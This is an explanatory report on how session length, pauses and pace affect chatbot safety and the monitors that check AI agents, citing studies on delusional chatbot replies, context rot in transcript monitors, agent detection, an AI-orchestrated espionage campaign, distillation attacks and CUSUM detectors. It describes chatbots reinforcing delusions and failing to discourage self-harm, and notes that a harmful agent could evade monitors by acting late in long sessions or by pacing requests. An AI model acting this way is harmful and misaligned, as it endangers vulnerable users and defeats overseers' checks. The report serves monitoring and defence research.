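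Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Romance may make conversations longer, because someone who believes a chatbot loves them has a reason to stay. Conversations tended to continue for substantially longer after a message expressing romance or friendship, which fits this explanation. Length may also weaken the safeguards that should have prevented the romance. Moore and colleagues consider both explanations possible. Something else could also cause both the romance and the length, such as a manic episode, in which a person may sleep little, write all night and develop delusions with or without a chatbot.

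The logs aren't enough to settle this, because everyone in the sample had shown signs of delusion. Calculating how much more likely a long conversation is to be delusional would require comparable logs from people who talk to chatbots just as much and remain well. These are also extreme cases, many of them from a support group, so they can't be used to estimate how common such episodes are.

In *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers used these logs to test the effect of history directly. They took stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 users' conversations and had newer models reply to the users' real messages. They then repeated the test with more of the original conversation included before each stretch. The user's latest message was the same in both tests, so a changed request could not explain a difference in the replies.

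With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. After allowing for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, the researchers estimated that for every 100 extra messages, replies that encouraged a personal relationship became about 6 percentage points more common, delusional replies about 4 points more common, and replies that discouraged harm about 4 points less common. They found no clear effect on flattery or active help with harm.

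This is probably the strongest evidence that a long history can make an assistant less safe, but it doesn't isolate the effect of turn count. The extra messages came from the same delusional conversations, so longer histories also contained more delusion. A hundred messages about recipes might have had no effect. Tests with long histories could also use only conversations with enough earlier messages, so the mix of conversations changed with the length. Because the chatbot had often failed already, the figures are failure rates at a given point, not hazards.

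The choice of model affected the share of delusional replies far more than 100 extra messages did. In the main test, that share ranged from about 11 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini to about 70 per cent for a version of Grok 4.20. A company worried about these conversations would gain more from changing the model than from shortening the chats.

### Heavy use over days and weeks

Trials of wellbeing measure total use over time, not the length of a single session. OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation, but not to long or short use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the registered questions, which were about the differences between voice and text and between personal and non-personal topics.

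*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that participants were less lonely after four weeks but socialised less with other people. It also reports higher emotional dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use. Every group used a chatbot, so the changes in loneliness and socialising could reflect holidays or the season. Participants also chose how long to chat each day, so if heavy users did worse, the chatbot might have harmed them, or people already struggling might have used it more.

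Other evidence suggests a benefit, at least in the short term. In a week-long study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. Loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, but chatbot users were less lonely than that group on most days. The results include only people who completed all seven days, which may have left out some who disliked the experience. They don't rule out harm to a small minority, but they are a reason not to treat an hour with a companion chatbot as a warning sign on its own.

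### When the clock does the damage

None of these studies varied the time between messages while keeping the messages the same. A language model has no clock, so a pause can change its reply only through something the software does or adds to the text. This happened in spring 2026 because of a fault in Claude Code.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on 26 March the company changed how Claude Code handled sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when the user returned, to save computation. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

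For those two weeks, an idle gap was a good predictor of bad behaviour. If the woman had been writing code with Claude that evening, her seventy-minute dinner would have been long enough to trigger the fault, but six hours of work without a break would not have triggered it. Even then, total elapsed time would have been a poor predictor, because the fault depended on the longest single pause. The model itself had not drifted, so reminding it to follow its instructions would not have restored the missing reasoning.

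### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would vary conversation length and pauses while keeping the test fixed. Researchers would write a set of final messages, including requests that the assistant should refuse, disclosures of suicidal thoughts, and tasks that depend on an instruction from the first turn. They would place each message after 0, 10, 50 or 150 turns of conversation and compare the replies. Each copy of a conversation would get only one test message and contain no earlier failure, so the failure rate at each length would be the hazard at that point.

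In one version, the earlier turns would be about an unrelated subject, such as recipes. In another, they would be harmless but on the same subject as the test. In a third, the user would already have made the harmful request several times and the assistant would have refused. Comparing these would separate the effect of length from the effects of subject and pressure, which Salmani and Lewis could not do. To separate the effect of the number of turns from that of the number of tokens, researchers could compare 50 turns of 600 tokens with 150 turns of 200 tokens, which both total 30,000 tokens.

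They would run each conversation in the real product, once without a break and once with a seventy-minute or overnight pause before the final message. Replaying transcripts through the model alone would miss faults like the one in Claude Code. Another version would add timestamps to the text to test whether they change the model's behavior. The people or models that judge the replies should see only the final exchange, so that a long or hostile history doesn't influence them.

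To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1 to 2 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 conversations at each of the two lengths they were comparing. At 150 turns of 600 tokens each, 2,300 conversations come to roughly 200 million tokens, which a large AI company could easily process.

If the assistant failed more often after unrelated turns, the company would have good reason to limit turns and send the assistant scheduled reminders. If failures rose only when the earlier turns were on the same subject, it would be better to monitor content. If they rose only after pauses, that would suggest a software fault, or a problem with timestamps if only the version with timestamps was affected.

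A scripted user can't change during a conversation, so studying how people change requires a separate trial. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to chat for two hours in one sitting or for four half-hours spread over the day, which would vary session length while keeping total use the same. They could also include a group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did this by having some participants use the companion app Replika every day for 21 days while others played word games. Assigning long sessions to people who are already delusional would be unethical, so researchers would have to compare their existing logs with those of equally heavy users who stayed well.

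## Do monitors miss more in long sessions?

Long sessions could be less safe even if assistants never drifted, because the monitor has more to read. Many monitors are language models, and Chroma's *Context Rot* (July 2025) found that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. A monitor with this weakness might miss a dangerous action in a long transcript that it would catch in a short one.

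If monitors miss more in long sessions, an unflagged long session is more likely to be harmful than an unflagged short one, even if harm is equally common in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one session in 10,000 is harmful whatever its length, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful short sessions but only 50 per cent of the harmful long ones. Among unflagged sessions, one short session in 100,000 would be harmful, compared with one long session in 20,000. This fivefold difference would come entirely from the monitor's misses, not from worse behaviour by users or assistants in long sessions.

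### A dangerous action after 800,000 tokens

Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) measured how monitors perform on longer ones. Martin and Roger asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the agent had taken any harmful action in each transcript. Their instructions resembled those Anthropic uses for automated checks, and they adjusted the wording until each model flagged fewer than 2 per cent of clean transcripts.

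The main test used transcripts in which a coding agent does something subtly dangerous, such as disabling a firewall. When Martin and Roger added 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work to the start of these transcripts, the models missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often than without it.

These multiples depend on how often each model missed the actions to begin with. If one monitor's miss rate rose from 2 to 60 per cent and another's from 30 to 60 per cent, the first increase would be thirtyfold and the second only twofold, but both monitors would end up missing the same share. The monitor with the thirtyfold increase is therefore not necessarily the worst.

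A second test used harmful commands that were easy to recognise. The researchers added one to a single step of an otherwise clean transcript. The command either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. All three models missed these commands more often in long transcripts, and none caught every one. A harmful agent could therefore improve its chances of avoiding detection by waiting until late in a session.

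The models did worst when the dangerous action came in the middle. One monitor that answered without reasoning caught only 5 per cent of the subtle actions when 500,000 tokens of harmless work came before the action and 100,000 came after it. Opus 4.6 lost much less accuracy when it reasoned at length before answering.

All three models now have successors, which may do better. Whatever the size of the effect today, it comes from the amount of text, so elapsed time would predict it poorly.

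### Remedies that worked in part

More reasoning usually helped, but GPT-5.4 did no better with a larger reasoning allowance in the main test. Opus 4.6 did not always use its extra allowance.

Martin and Roger also ran the monitor at several points in the session, each time on everything up to that point, so every action was fairly recent at some check. More frequent checks caught more, but they probably can't remove the whole problem. In the main test, the dangerous transcript came last, after the 800,000 harmless tokens, and the models still missed far more than they did without those tokens.

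As another remedy, the researchers inserted a line after each of the agent's steps that told the monitor to look for malicious actions. This resembles Anthropic's long-conversation reminder, except that it goes to the monitor. It helped with the obvious commands, but not with the subtle actions when they had 300,000 harmless tokens on either side.

Training produced narrow gains. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an older model, on 65,000-token transcripts containing made-up one-line attacks. It became much better at finding very similar attacks, but its improvement on subtle ones was not statistically significant. They also tried training it on artificial records, such as a company spending log with approval rules. The best of these versions improved slightly on the obvious commands and got worse on the subtle actions. Better training data might still work, and results from one older model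 are limited evidence.

In all these tests, the attack took up a short stretch of the transcript. Harm spread across hundreds of steps could be harder to find, because the monitor would have to connect actions that look innocent on their own.

### Monitors that held up

Other monitors cope well with longer sessions. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied services in which one system handles several customers' data and might give one customer's details to another. A single transcript may not reveal such a leak, because a stranger's address looks like any other address. Xu therefore gave the monitor two runs of the same request, changing only the other customer's data between them, and instructed it to block the reply if the stated detail differed.

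Nine models averaged 90 per cent on single exchanges, where guessing would score 50. Xu then tested seven of them on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, placing the important detail halfway through each session. Two models, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 percentage points as the sessions got longer. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average declined smoothly with length, but no individual model followed that curve, and scores on short sessions did not predict which models would decline.

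A clear rule for comparing runs may protect somewhat against this decline. Monitors that saw both runs but had no such rule averaged 66 per cent on single exchanges and 56 per cent at 16 turns. With the rule, they averaged 90 and 86 per cent. This evidence is only suggestive, because the averages again obscure differences between models and the figures for single exchanges include two extra models. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also fairly old.

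The mental-health system that Areias and colleagues tested in July 2026 also showed no statistically significant decline in detection as conversations got longer. In simulated conversations of up to ten turns, it caught 87 per cent of self-harm cases and 97 per cent of cases of harm to others. In those of 11 to 18 turns, it caught 91 per cent of both. Only 47 conversations were longer than 18 turns, which is too few to show whether the system would still work in a conversation of 150.

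Some detectors still work on prompts of more than 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues hid requests for help with cyber attacks in large amounts of ordinary code and compared the detectors' results with those for short prompts.

| Detector | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, very long prompts | False alarms, very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
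| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe that uses its highest single-token scores | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Probe that uses its highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Long prompts can make the probes miss harmful requests or raise false alarms. If a probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, a harmful request of 100 tokens may be only about one part in 9,000 and barely change the average. Using only the highest scores avoids this, but a longer prompt then gives harmless tokens more chances to score highly, so false alarms accumulate much as they do with repeated checks. Scoring windows of ten tokens was a good compromise.

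A probe trained on very long prompts missed only 1.3 per cent of the long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on long prompts than on short ones, but the short and long attacks were different requests, so this does not mean that length helped it.

### Why the results can all be true

Part of the difference is scale. At 600 tokens a turn, an 18-turn conversation contains about 11,000 tokens, while Martin and Roger added 800,000. A monitor could read 11,000 tokens easily and still struggle with 800,000.

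The tasks also differ. Xu's monitors had to compare one named detail in two runs, whereas the coding monitors had to notice any harmful action among thousands of ordinary ones. The attacks on Gemini were plainly worded requests placed at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Their position also made some of them easier to find than an action in the middle of a transcript.

More text can help a monitor when it contains more evidence. In tests by Ozmen and Majumdar, Llama Guard 4 read either two or six turns of attacks that would succeed. It caught 4 per cent of them with two turns and 24 per cent with six, because these attacks become more explicit as they continue. Someone in a mental-health crisis may also mention the danger several times. But if an agent disables a firewall once, there is only one piece of evidence, and further harmless work makes it harder to find.

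The mental-health system also checks each message as it arrives, together with the earlier ones, so the newest message is always at the end of its input. In Martin and Roger's main test, the monitor instead judged each transcript once, after it was finished. A company that tests its monitor using one of these methods but runs it using the other could badly misjudge how much the monitor misses.

Session length may change which cases a monitor misses even when its average accuracy stays steady. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) report in *The Illusion of Robustness* that irrelevant context can flip a model's individual answers while hardly changing its overall accuracy. A monitor could catch 90 per cent of a set of harmful cases whether the session is short or long, but miss different ones at each length.

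### Classifiers that read only part of a session

A monitor can keep its input short by discarding part of the conversation. Hu and colleagues' jailbreak detector keeps only the latest 24 messages and truncates each one, so its input never exceeds 6,144 tokens, however long the conversation runs.

Their test provides little evidence about how much this cap hurts detection. The conversations had between 2 and 102 messages, but the median was eight, so the cap made no difference to most of them. Some attacks in the training data escalate over as many as 34 messages. At that length, the detector would no longer have the first ten, which might include the user's stated purpose. If it ran after every message, it would eventually read the opening of each one, but never the first and the thirtieth together.

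In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) trained three safety classifiers on lists of the user's messages, without the assistant's replies, and compared them with versions trained on full conversations. The lists reduced the text for each conversation from over 3,000 tokens to fewer than 300.

| Classifier | Attacks caught, full conversation | Attacks caught, best list format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 94% |
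| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99% | 88% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75% | 25% |

Removing text helped one classifier and hurt the other two. Formatting mattered almost as much. Qwen3Guard caught 94 per cent of attacks when each message began with a hyphen, but only 34 per cent when the messages were numbered. Because the results depend so much on formatting, the method needs testing on the exact classifier that will use it. It would also be useless for monitoring an agent that misbehaves on its own, because the harmful actions are in the text Kim removed.

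### Would a monitor use a clock?

Engineers who give a monitor the elapsed time would also have to check whether the monitor uses it. The closest evidence comes from *Before You Continue* (2026), which introduced a test called TASC in November. TASC measures whether assistants notice that a user is about to break, or has just broken, a rule about timing.

In one example, a user has an appointment at 11.30 for a tooth extraction under sedation. The assistant has already explained that the user must stop drinking clear fluids two hours before arriving. At 10.05, the user asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3, one of the 13 models in the test, recommended steady sips, although the deadline had passed 35 minutes earlier.

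The models rarely missed violations because of arithmetic errors. When asked directly how much time had passed or remained, they answered 92.4 per cent of the questions correctly. When users made ordinary requests like the one about the water, the models caught only 30.5 per cent of the violations. Rates ranged from 0.1 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 84.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and no other model passed 50 per cent. Opus 5 also gave the most unnecessary warnings, in 7 per cent of the cases where the user was breaking no rule, compared with an average of 2 per cent.

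A smaller set of 33 scenarios tested both skills on the same conversations. When a model worked out the time correctly, it still missed the violation in 62 per cent of cases. Stating the elapsed time in the system prompt recovered 46 per cent of all misses in this set, but only 20 per cent in a matched part of the main set.

Models caught 36 per cent of violations when every message had a timestamp. They caught 19 per cent when they had only the current time and the time of the earlier event, although those were enough to calculate the answer. Adding eight exchanges of small talk between the rule and the request, with the elapsed time unchanged, lowered the share caught from 19 to 13 per cent. Adding two exchanges made little difference.

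These models were acting as assistants, so applying the results to monitors is an inference. A monitor might do better, because its only task is to look for problems and its instructions can specify which ones. Xu found that such instructions had a large effect in a test where the leaked detail was obviously wrong, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program could catch every case, but nine models averaged only 61 per cent. When Xu added a rule to check whether the detail was the right kind of information, the average for seven of them rose from 59 to 84 per cent.

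A timestamp alone would therefore probably add little. Engineers could use ordinary software to calculate the elapsed time and include it in a specific question to the monitor, such as "The user wrote 'I'm going to bed' six hours ago and has sent 40 messages since. Does this change your assessment of the conversation?" The answer might still be unreliable, so a company would need to test such questions on monitors before relying on the answers at all.

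### What length should change

If a monitor misses more in long sessions, the sensible response is to change how it reads them. Adding risk points to every long session would catch a few more harmful ones, but it would also flag many harmless ones and make the monitor no more accurate. Limiting session length would shorten the transcripts, but it would also interrupt work that a company could have checked in smaller pieces.

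Some monitors for coding agents already work at intervals. *Cadence* (2026) describes one called Wink, in which a language model inspects the agent's record after a fixed number of steps. The agent continues working during the inspection, and Wink adds guidance only if it finds a problem. *Cadence* criticises the fixed interval because it does not depend on what the agent is doing. Another system, LivePlan, instead reacts to patterns such as an agent repeating itself, but engineers have to adapt its rules to each new agent.

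A company could run the monitor at regular intervals and also whenever the agent does something sensitive, such as changing a security setting. The intervals should be based on the amount of new text rather than on time, because more text makes the monitor's job harder. In ten minutes, an agent might add almost nothing to the transcript or several hundred pages.

The amount a monitor reads at each check matters as well as the number of checks. Suppose an agent session reaches 800,000 tokens. If the monitor rereads the whole transcript after every 100,000 tokens, it reads 3.6 million in total, and its last inputs are as long as those that caused trouble in *Classifier Context Rot*. If it instead reads pieces of 100,000 tokens that overlap by 10,000, it reads about 880,000 in total and never more than 100,000 at once.

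A monitor that reads a session in pieces can miss context from earlier pieces. If an agent disables a firewall, for example, the user may have asked for that 300,000 tokens earlier. Each piece should come with the original task, any permissions the user has given and short notes on earlier concerns. OpenAI's safety summaries do something similar between chats. Notes can leave out details that matter later, so the monitor should also be able to look up the original text. Occasionally reading the whole session could also catch some of the harm that no single piece reveals. Each of these checks adds another chance of a false alarm, so the company would have to set its alarm threshold for all of them together.

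The right interval will differ between monitors, as Xu's results show. A company can find it by placing the same dangerous action early, midway and late in transcripts of several lengths, and recording how often its monitor catches the action. It should also measure false alarms on harmless transcripts of the same lengths. Mishra and colleagues showed why the lengths need to match. They compared harmful and harmless conversations of exactly three user turns, and one of their simpler scores, which rises when the subject changes, ranked the harmless conversation as more dangerous in about 92 per cent of pairs.

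None of this would require interrupting the woman writing about her brother. If the company checked every 25,000 tokens, it would check her session four times instead of once, and the seventy minutes she spent at dinner would not affect when those checks happened.

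## Is speed a useful signal, and what happens when users slow down?

Pace can give a monitor information that the transcript lacks. The woman who wrote about her brother sent 150 messages in four and a half hours. If the same messages had arrived in four minutes, the transcript would be identical. But nobody could have read the replies that quickly, so a program must have been sending them. The company would learn something about who or what was using the account, but not whether any harm was occurring.

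### What a fast session can reveal

Automation is the most obvious explanation for a very fast session. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes a test meant to let AI agents in and keep people out. Each of its three rounds includes a passage of 682 tokens on average. At a reading speed of five tokens a second, plus time to react and type a short answer, a person would need at least 148 seconds a round, or more than seven minutes in total. The median agent was about 21 times faster. The agents' times were measured, but the human times are estimates, and someone who skims could beat them.

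A high message rate can also mean that several people or programs are using one account. Two people who each send 45 messages an hour produce 90 together, but so does one person running two agents at that rate. Many Codex users run three or more agents at once. A message count can't distinguish a shared account from one person running several agents. Sharing an account may break the company's terms, but it's rarely dangerous.

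Speed alone is a poor test of whether an agent is stuck in a loop and wasting its owner's money. A stuck agent may send the same failing command every few seconds, but it can also be slow, and a healthy agent making many small edits is fast. Repeated commands in the transcript are better evidence.

### Telling software from people

Several groups have measured how well timing separates agents from people on websites. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 visits to a test site from each of six AI agents and three traditional web crawlers, and one visit from each of 30 people. They trained a separate classifier on each kind of signal to identify the visitor. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect.

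| Signal | Overall accuracy | F1 for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 86% | 0.54 |
| Settings of the encrypted connection | 77% | 0.97 |
| Technical headers sent with each request | 82% | 0.95 |
| Mouse, keyboard and scrolling (crawlers excluded) | 100% | 1.00 |

Timing had the second-highest accuracy overall but was by far the worst signal for recognising people. It recognised crawlers almost perfectly, which raised its average. If precision and recall for humans were similar, the timing classifier missed nearly half of the people. It also needed a long visit, as its average F1 was only about 0.3 after the first few requests. One reason is that an agent's pace varies. ChatGPT's agent took roughly 700 seconds in 7 of its 30 trials, far longer than in the rest.

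Timing works better as a signal on a much smaller scale, such as the gaps between keystrokes. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students and found that the students left much longer and more variable gaps than the agents did. Three agents typed with average gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds, and others pasted their text. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movements identified almost every visitor correctly.

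Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, used 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser to test their expectation that agents can be recognised by pauses to think followed by bursts of action. Their detector recognised every agent even without the features designed to capture pauses and bursts. The number of mouse movements per second and the variation in how long each click lasted were enough. Both are traces of the software that controls the browser, so a company that receives only text through a programming interface would not see them.

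In the same study, detectors trained only to separate humans from traditional bots labelled up to 39 per cent of the agents as human. After the researchers added a separate category for agents, one version labelled no humans as agents, but it still mistook about 1.5 per cent of human sessions for bots. A detector based on a single feature caught every agent, but only because it labelled every visitor an agent, which is why a detection rate of 100 per cent is meaningless without the false-alarm rate.

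These figures also come from favourable conditions, since the people were solving visual puzzles and the bots were simulated. Researchers sometimes avoid setting a cut-off. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), which studies agents that fill in surveys, reports completion times but does not use a time limit to fail respondents. Those times exclude the consent page, partly because some sessions had been open well before anyone began the survey.

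### Why speed says little about intent

None of these studies measures what share of fast users are harmful. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), an early experiment, used a decoy server to attract attackers. The researchers' own AI agents usually responded within 1.7 seconds, but so did most of the ordinary bots that attacked the server. Response time could separate software from people, but not AI agents from ordinary bots.

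Most agents now do legitimate work, so the usefulness of speed as a signal depends on the product. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 per cent of harmful sessions run faster than a person could type. On a coding service where 60 per cent of harmless sessions are also that fast, high speed has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and hardly changes the estimated risk. On a companion app where only 1 per cent of harmless sessions are that fast, the ratio is 90. Even there, if harm is rare enough, most of the fast sessions could be people testing scripts.

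### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case involving request rates. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored, using Claude Code to try to break into the systems of about 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a handful of cases. It split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and told Claude that the work was defensive security testing.

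Anthropic used timing mainly to work out how much of the attack Claude had carried out alone. It concluded from the tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing findings and approving the next step. Anthropic also noticed that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files instead of explaining things to a person.

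It is less clear what part timing played in the detection. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", but "sustained" could refer to the attack's duration, its volume or the repetition of suspicious content. Anthropic later announced better classifiers for cyber attacks and prototypes of early detection systems, but no speed limit.

The speed was less extraordinary than it first sounded. Anthropic announced "thousands of requests per second" but corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. No human hacker could match that, but ten coding agents each making a request every five seconds would together make two per second. A legitimate security firm using agents to test 30 clients might have made requests at about the same rate.

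Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors. Orchestration may show up in timing, for example when many agents start together, but ordinary developers also coordinate agents.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Anthropic got a more useful clue from timing between accounts. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, which is common and legitimate when the stronger model's owner agrees. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it covertly, with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges.

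DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic, had identical usage patterns and shared payment methods, which Anthropic took as signs that one operator was spreading its requests across them. Anthropic attributed the three campaigns to particular companies using internet addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure behind the accounts and, in some cases, information from other companies. Timing also helped with MiniMax, whose activity matched its public product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

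Coordination is better evidence than speed because it's harder to explain innocently. If 300 apparently unconnected accounts go quiet in the same minute and resume together, they probably have a common operator, whereas a pause in one account may only mean that its owner took a break. A network fault or a popular scheduling tool could also produce the coordinated pattern, so the company would have to check its other customers' traffic from the same time.

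Monitoring each account's pace would have missed much of this activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives enough figures to calculate rough averages for four later campaigns.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | Up to about 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
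| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

Spread evenly over 24 hours, the Alibaba figure is about 36 requests an hour, close to the woman's 33 turns an hour. But she stopped after one evening, so a daily total would separate the two cases better than an hourly rate. The average Moonshot account made about 56 requests in ten days, about a third of what she sent that night. No pace threshold could catch the Moonshot accounts without flagging a very large number of ordinary users.

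These are averages, and some accounts were probably much busier than others. Zhipu rotated through its accounts, so each may have sent requests quickly while in use. The figure for Zhipu is also correct only if all the requests Anthropic counted came from those 273 accounts.

Anthropic now combines account metadata and signs of irregular activity with classifiers that look for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It also summarises that reasoning before showing it, which makes copied answers less useful for training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic has not published how much timing contributed to that reduction.

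The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), though customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the system blocks. If that rate applies to each request rather than each account, false alarms would add up over a long agent session, as they do whenever a monitor checks every turn.

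### What slowing down costs

Once people know a speed threshold, they can stay below it. Suppose a company flags every account that makes more than 60 requests an hour. A harmful task that needs 10,000 requests would take about 17 hours at 600 an hour, but about a week at 60. The threshold wouldn't delay someone who wants a single dangerous answer.

A limit on each account mostly means that a company copying a model needs more accounts, which it has to create, pay for and replace after bans. Alibaba already had a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first, and quickly moved its traffic there. Delay may hurt such a company more than the expense of extra accounts, because the answers lose value when a better model comes out. MiniMax's rapid switch to Anthropic's new model fits this.

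Delay also hinders intruders, because it gives the victim more time to notice them or cancel a stolen password. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If a limit had slowed the attack to three days, the victim would have had much longer to respond, even if nobody had detected the attack from its pace.

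Automation makes it easier to adapt. A Russian espionage group in the same report used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuild it until they didn't. People could test a pace threshold in a similar way, although those agents were not testing Anthropic's limits.

An agent that disguises one signal may still be detectable through others. Choudhary and colleagues had agents replay real people's mouse movements with human-like delays, and their detector still recognised all 524 sessions. Kang and colleagues judged that imitating human request timing would take moderate effort, while imitating detailed human behaviour or altering the encrypted connection would take more. They didn't test this, and neither study covered every way of controlling a browser.

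### Adding up weak suspicions

A monitor can also add up evidence from turn to turn, so that several mildly suspicious messages eventually trigger an alarm. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is a standard way to do this. At each turn, the monitor adds the turn's suspicion score to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero:

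new total = max(0, old total + score − allowance)

Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 5. A user whose turns all score 1.0 adds 0.5 to the total each time and triggers the alarm at turn 10. A user whose turns all score 0.7 adds only 0.2 each time and triggers it at turn 25, while a user who stays at 0.5 adds nothing and never triggers it.

| Score on every turn | Alarm with allowance 0.5 | Alarm with allowance 0.3 |
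|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Turn 10 | Turn 8 |
| 0.7 | Turn 25 | Turn 13 |
| 0.6 | Turn 50 | Turn 17 |
| 0.5 | Never | Turn 25 |
| 0.4 | Never | Turn 50 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never |

Choosing the allowance therefore means choosing how much slow misuse to tolerate. Reducing it to 0.3 catches the user whose score stays at 0.5, but also flags a harmless user whose conversation about crime novels scores 0.4 for 50 turns.

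The reset to zero prevents earlier harmless turns from delaying the alarm. Without it, 100 harmless turns that each scored 0.1 would bring the total to −40, and a user who then became dangerous could send 90 messages scoring 1.0 before the alarm, instead of ten.

This detector counts turns and doesn't measure elapsed time. Waiting an hour between messages would defeat a limit on requests per hour, but it doesn't change this detector's total. Slowing down helps a user avoid detection only if it means making each message less suspicious. But if the company resets the total after a pause or when the user opens a new chat, pausing or starting a new chat also helps.

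*SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to jailbreaks spread over several turns. It converts each risk score to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of harm) and sets the allowance to the average for harmless conversations. The total should stay near zero in a harmless conversation and climb steadily during an attack. When the total is high but still below the alarm level, the system investigates further before deciding. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM alarms to detect failing agent runs before they end.

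If the allowance is badly chosen, length alone can trigger the alarm. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the same test within a single prompt to find stretches of text that are unusually hard for a model to predict. The main experiments subtract a baseline and set the allowance to zero. An allowance of −0.5 gave better F1 scores on all six models. But a negative allowance adds to the total even when the text is ordinary, so a long enough harmless prompt should trigger the alarm.

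The detector also depends on knowing what normal scores look like. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) says the aim is to limit false alarms while raising true ones quickly, and notes that what is normal at one turn may depend on earlier turns. Şenol's baseline dialogues were themselves declining, and he found that CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o-mini caught only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

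Clustered errors can also cause false alarms. Ten mistaken scores of 1.0 in a row for a novelist's murder scene set off the alarm as quickly as a real threat would, so the alarm should lead to a closer reading of the conversation before the company restricts the account.

### What still works against a patient user

Keeping the total across sessions prevents users from clearing it by opening a new chat. If it reset, with the numbers above, someone could send nine messages scoring 1.0 in every chat and never reach 5. OpenAI's safety summaries already carry some written context between chats, though linking sessions reduces users' privacy. Harmless turns would gradually lower the total, both for innocent users and for those who mix harmless requests with harmful ones. If one operator controls a group of accounts, the total also has to cover all of them, and shared payments and coordinated timing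 help identify those accounts.

Random checks work whether a user goes quickly or slowly. If a company reads one session in 100, chosen at random, and someone needs 200 sessions for a harmful project, there is an 87 per cent chance that reviewers read at least one of them. If reviewers recognise the harm only half the time, the chance of detection is still 63 per cent. Spreading the same work over more sessions makes a check more likely, although each session may then contain less evidence. Random checks are weak against harm that takes a single answer, because someone who needs only one session has a 1 per cent chance of being checked.

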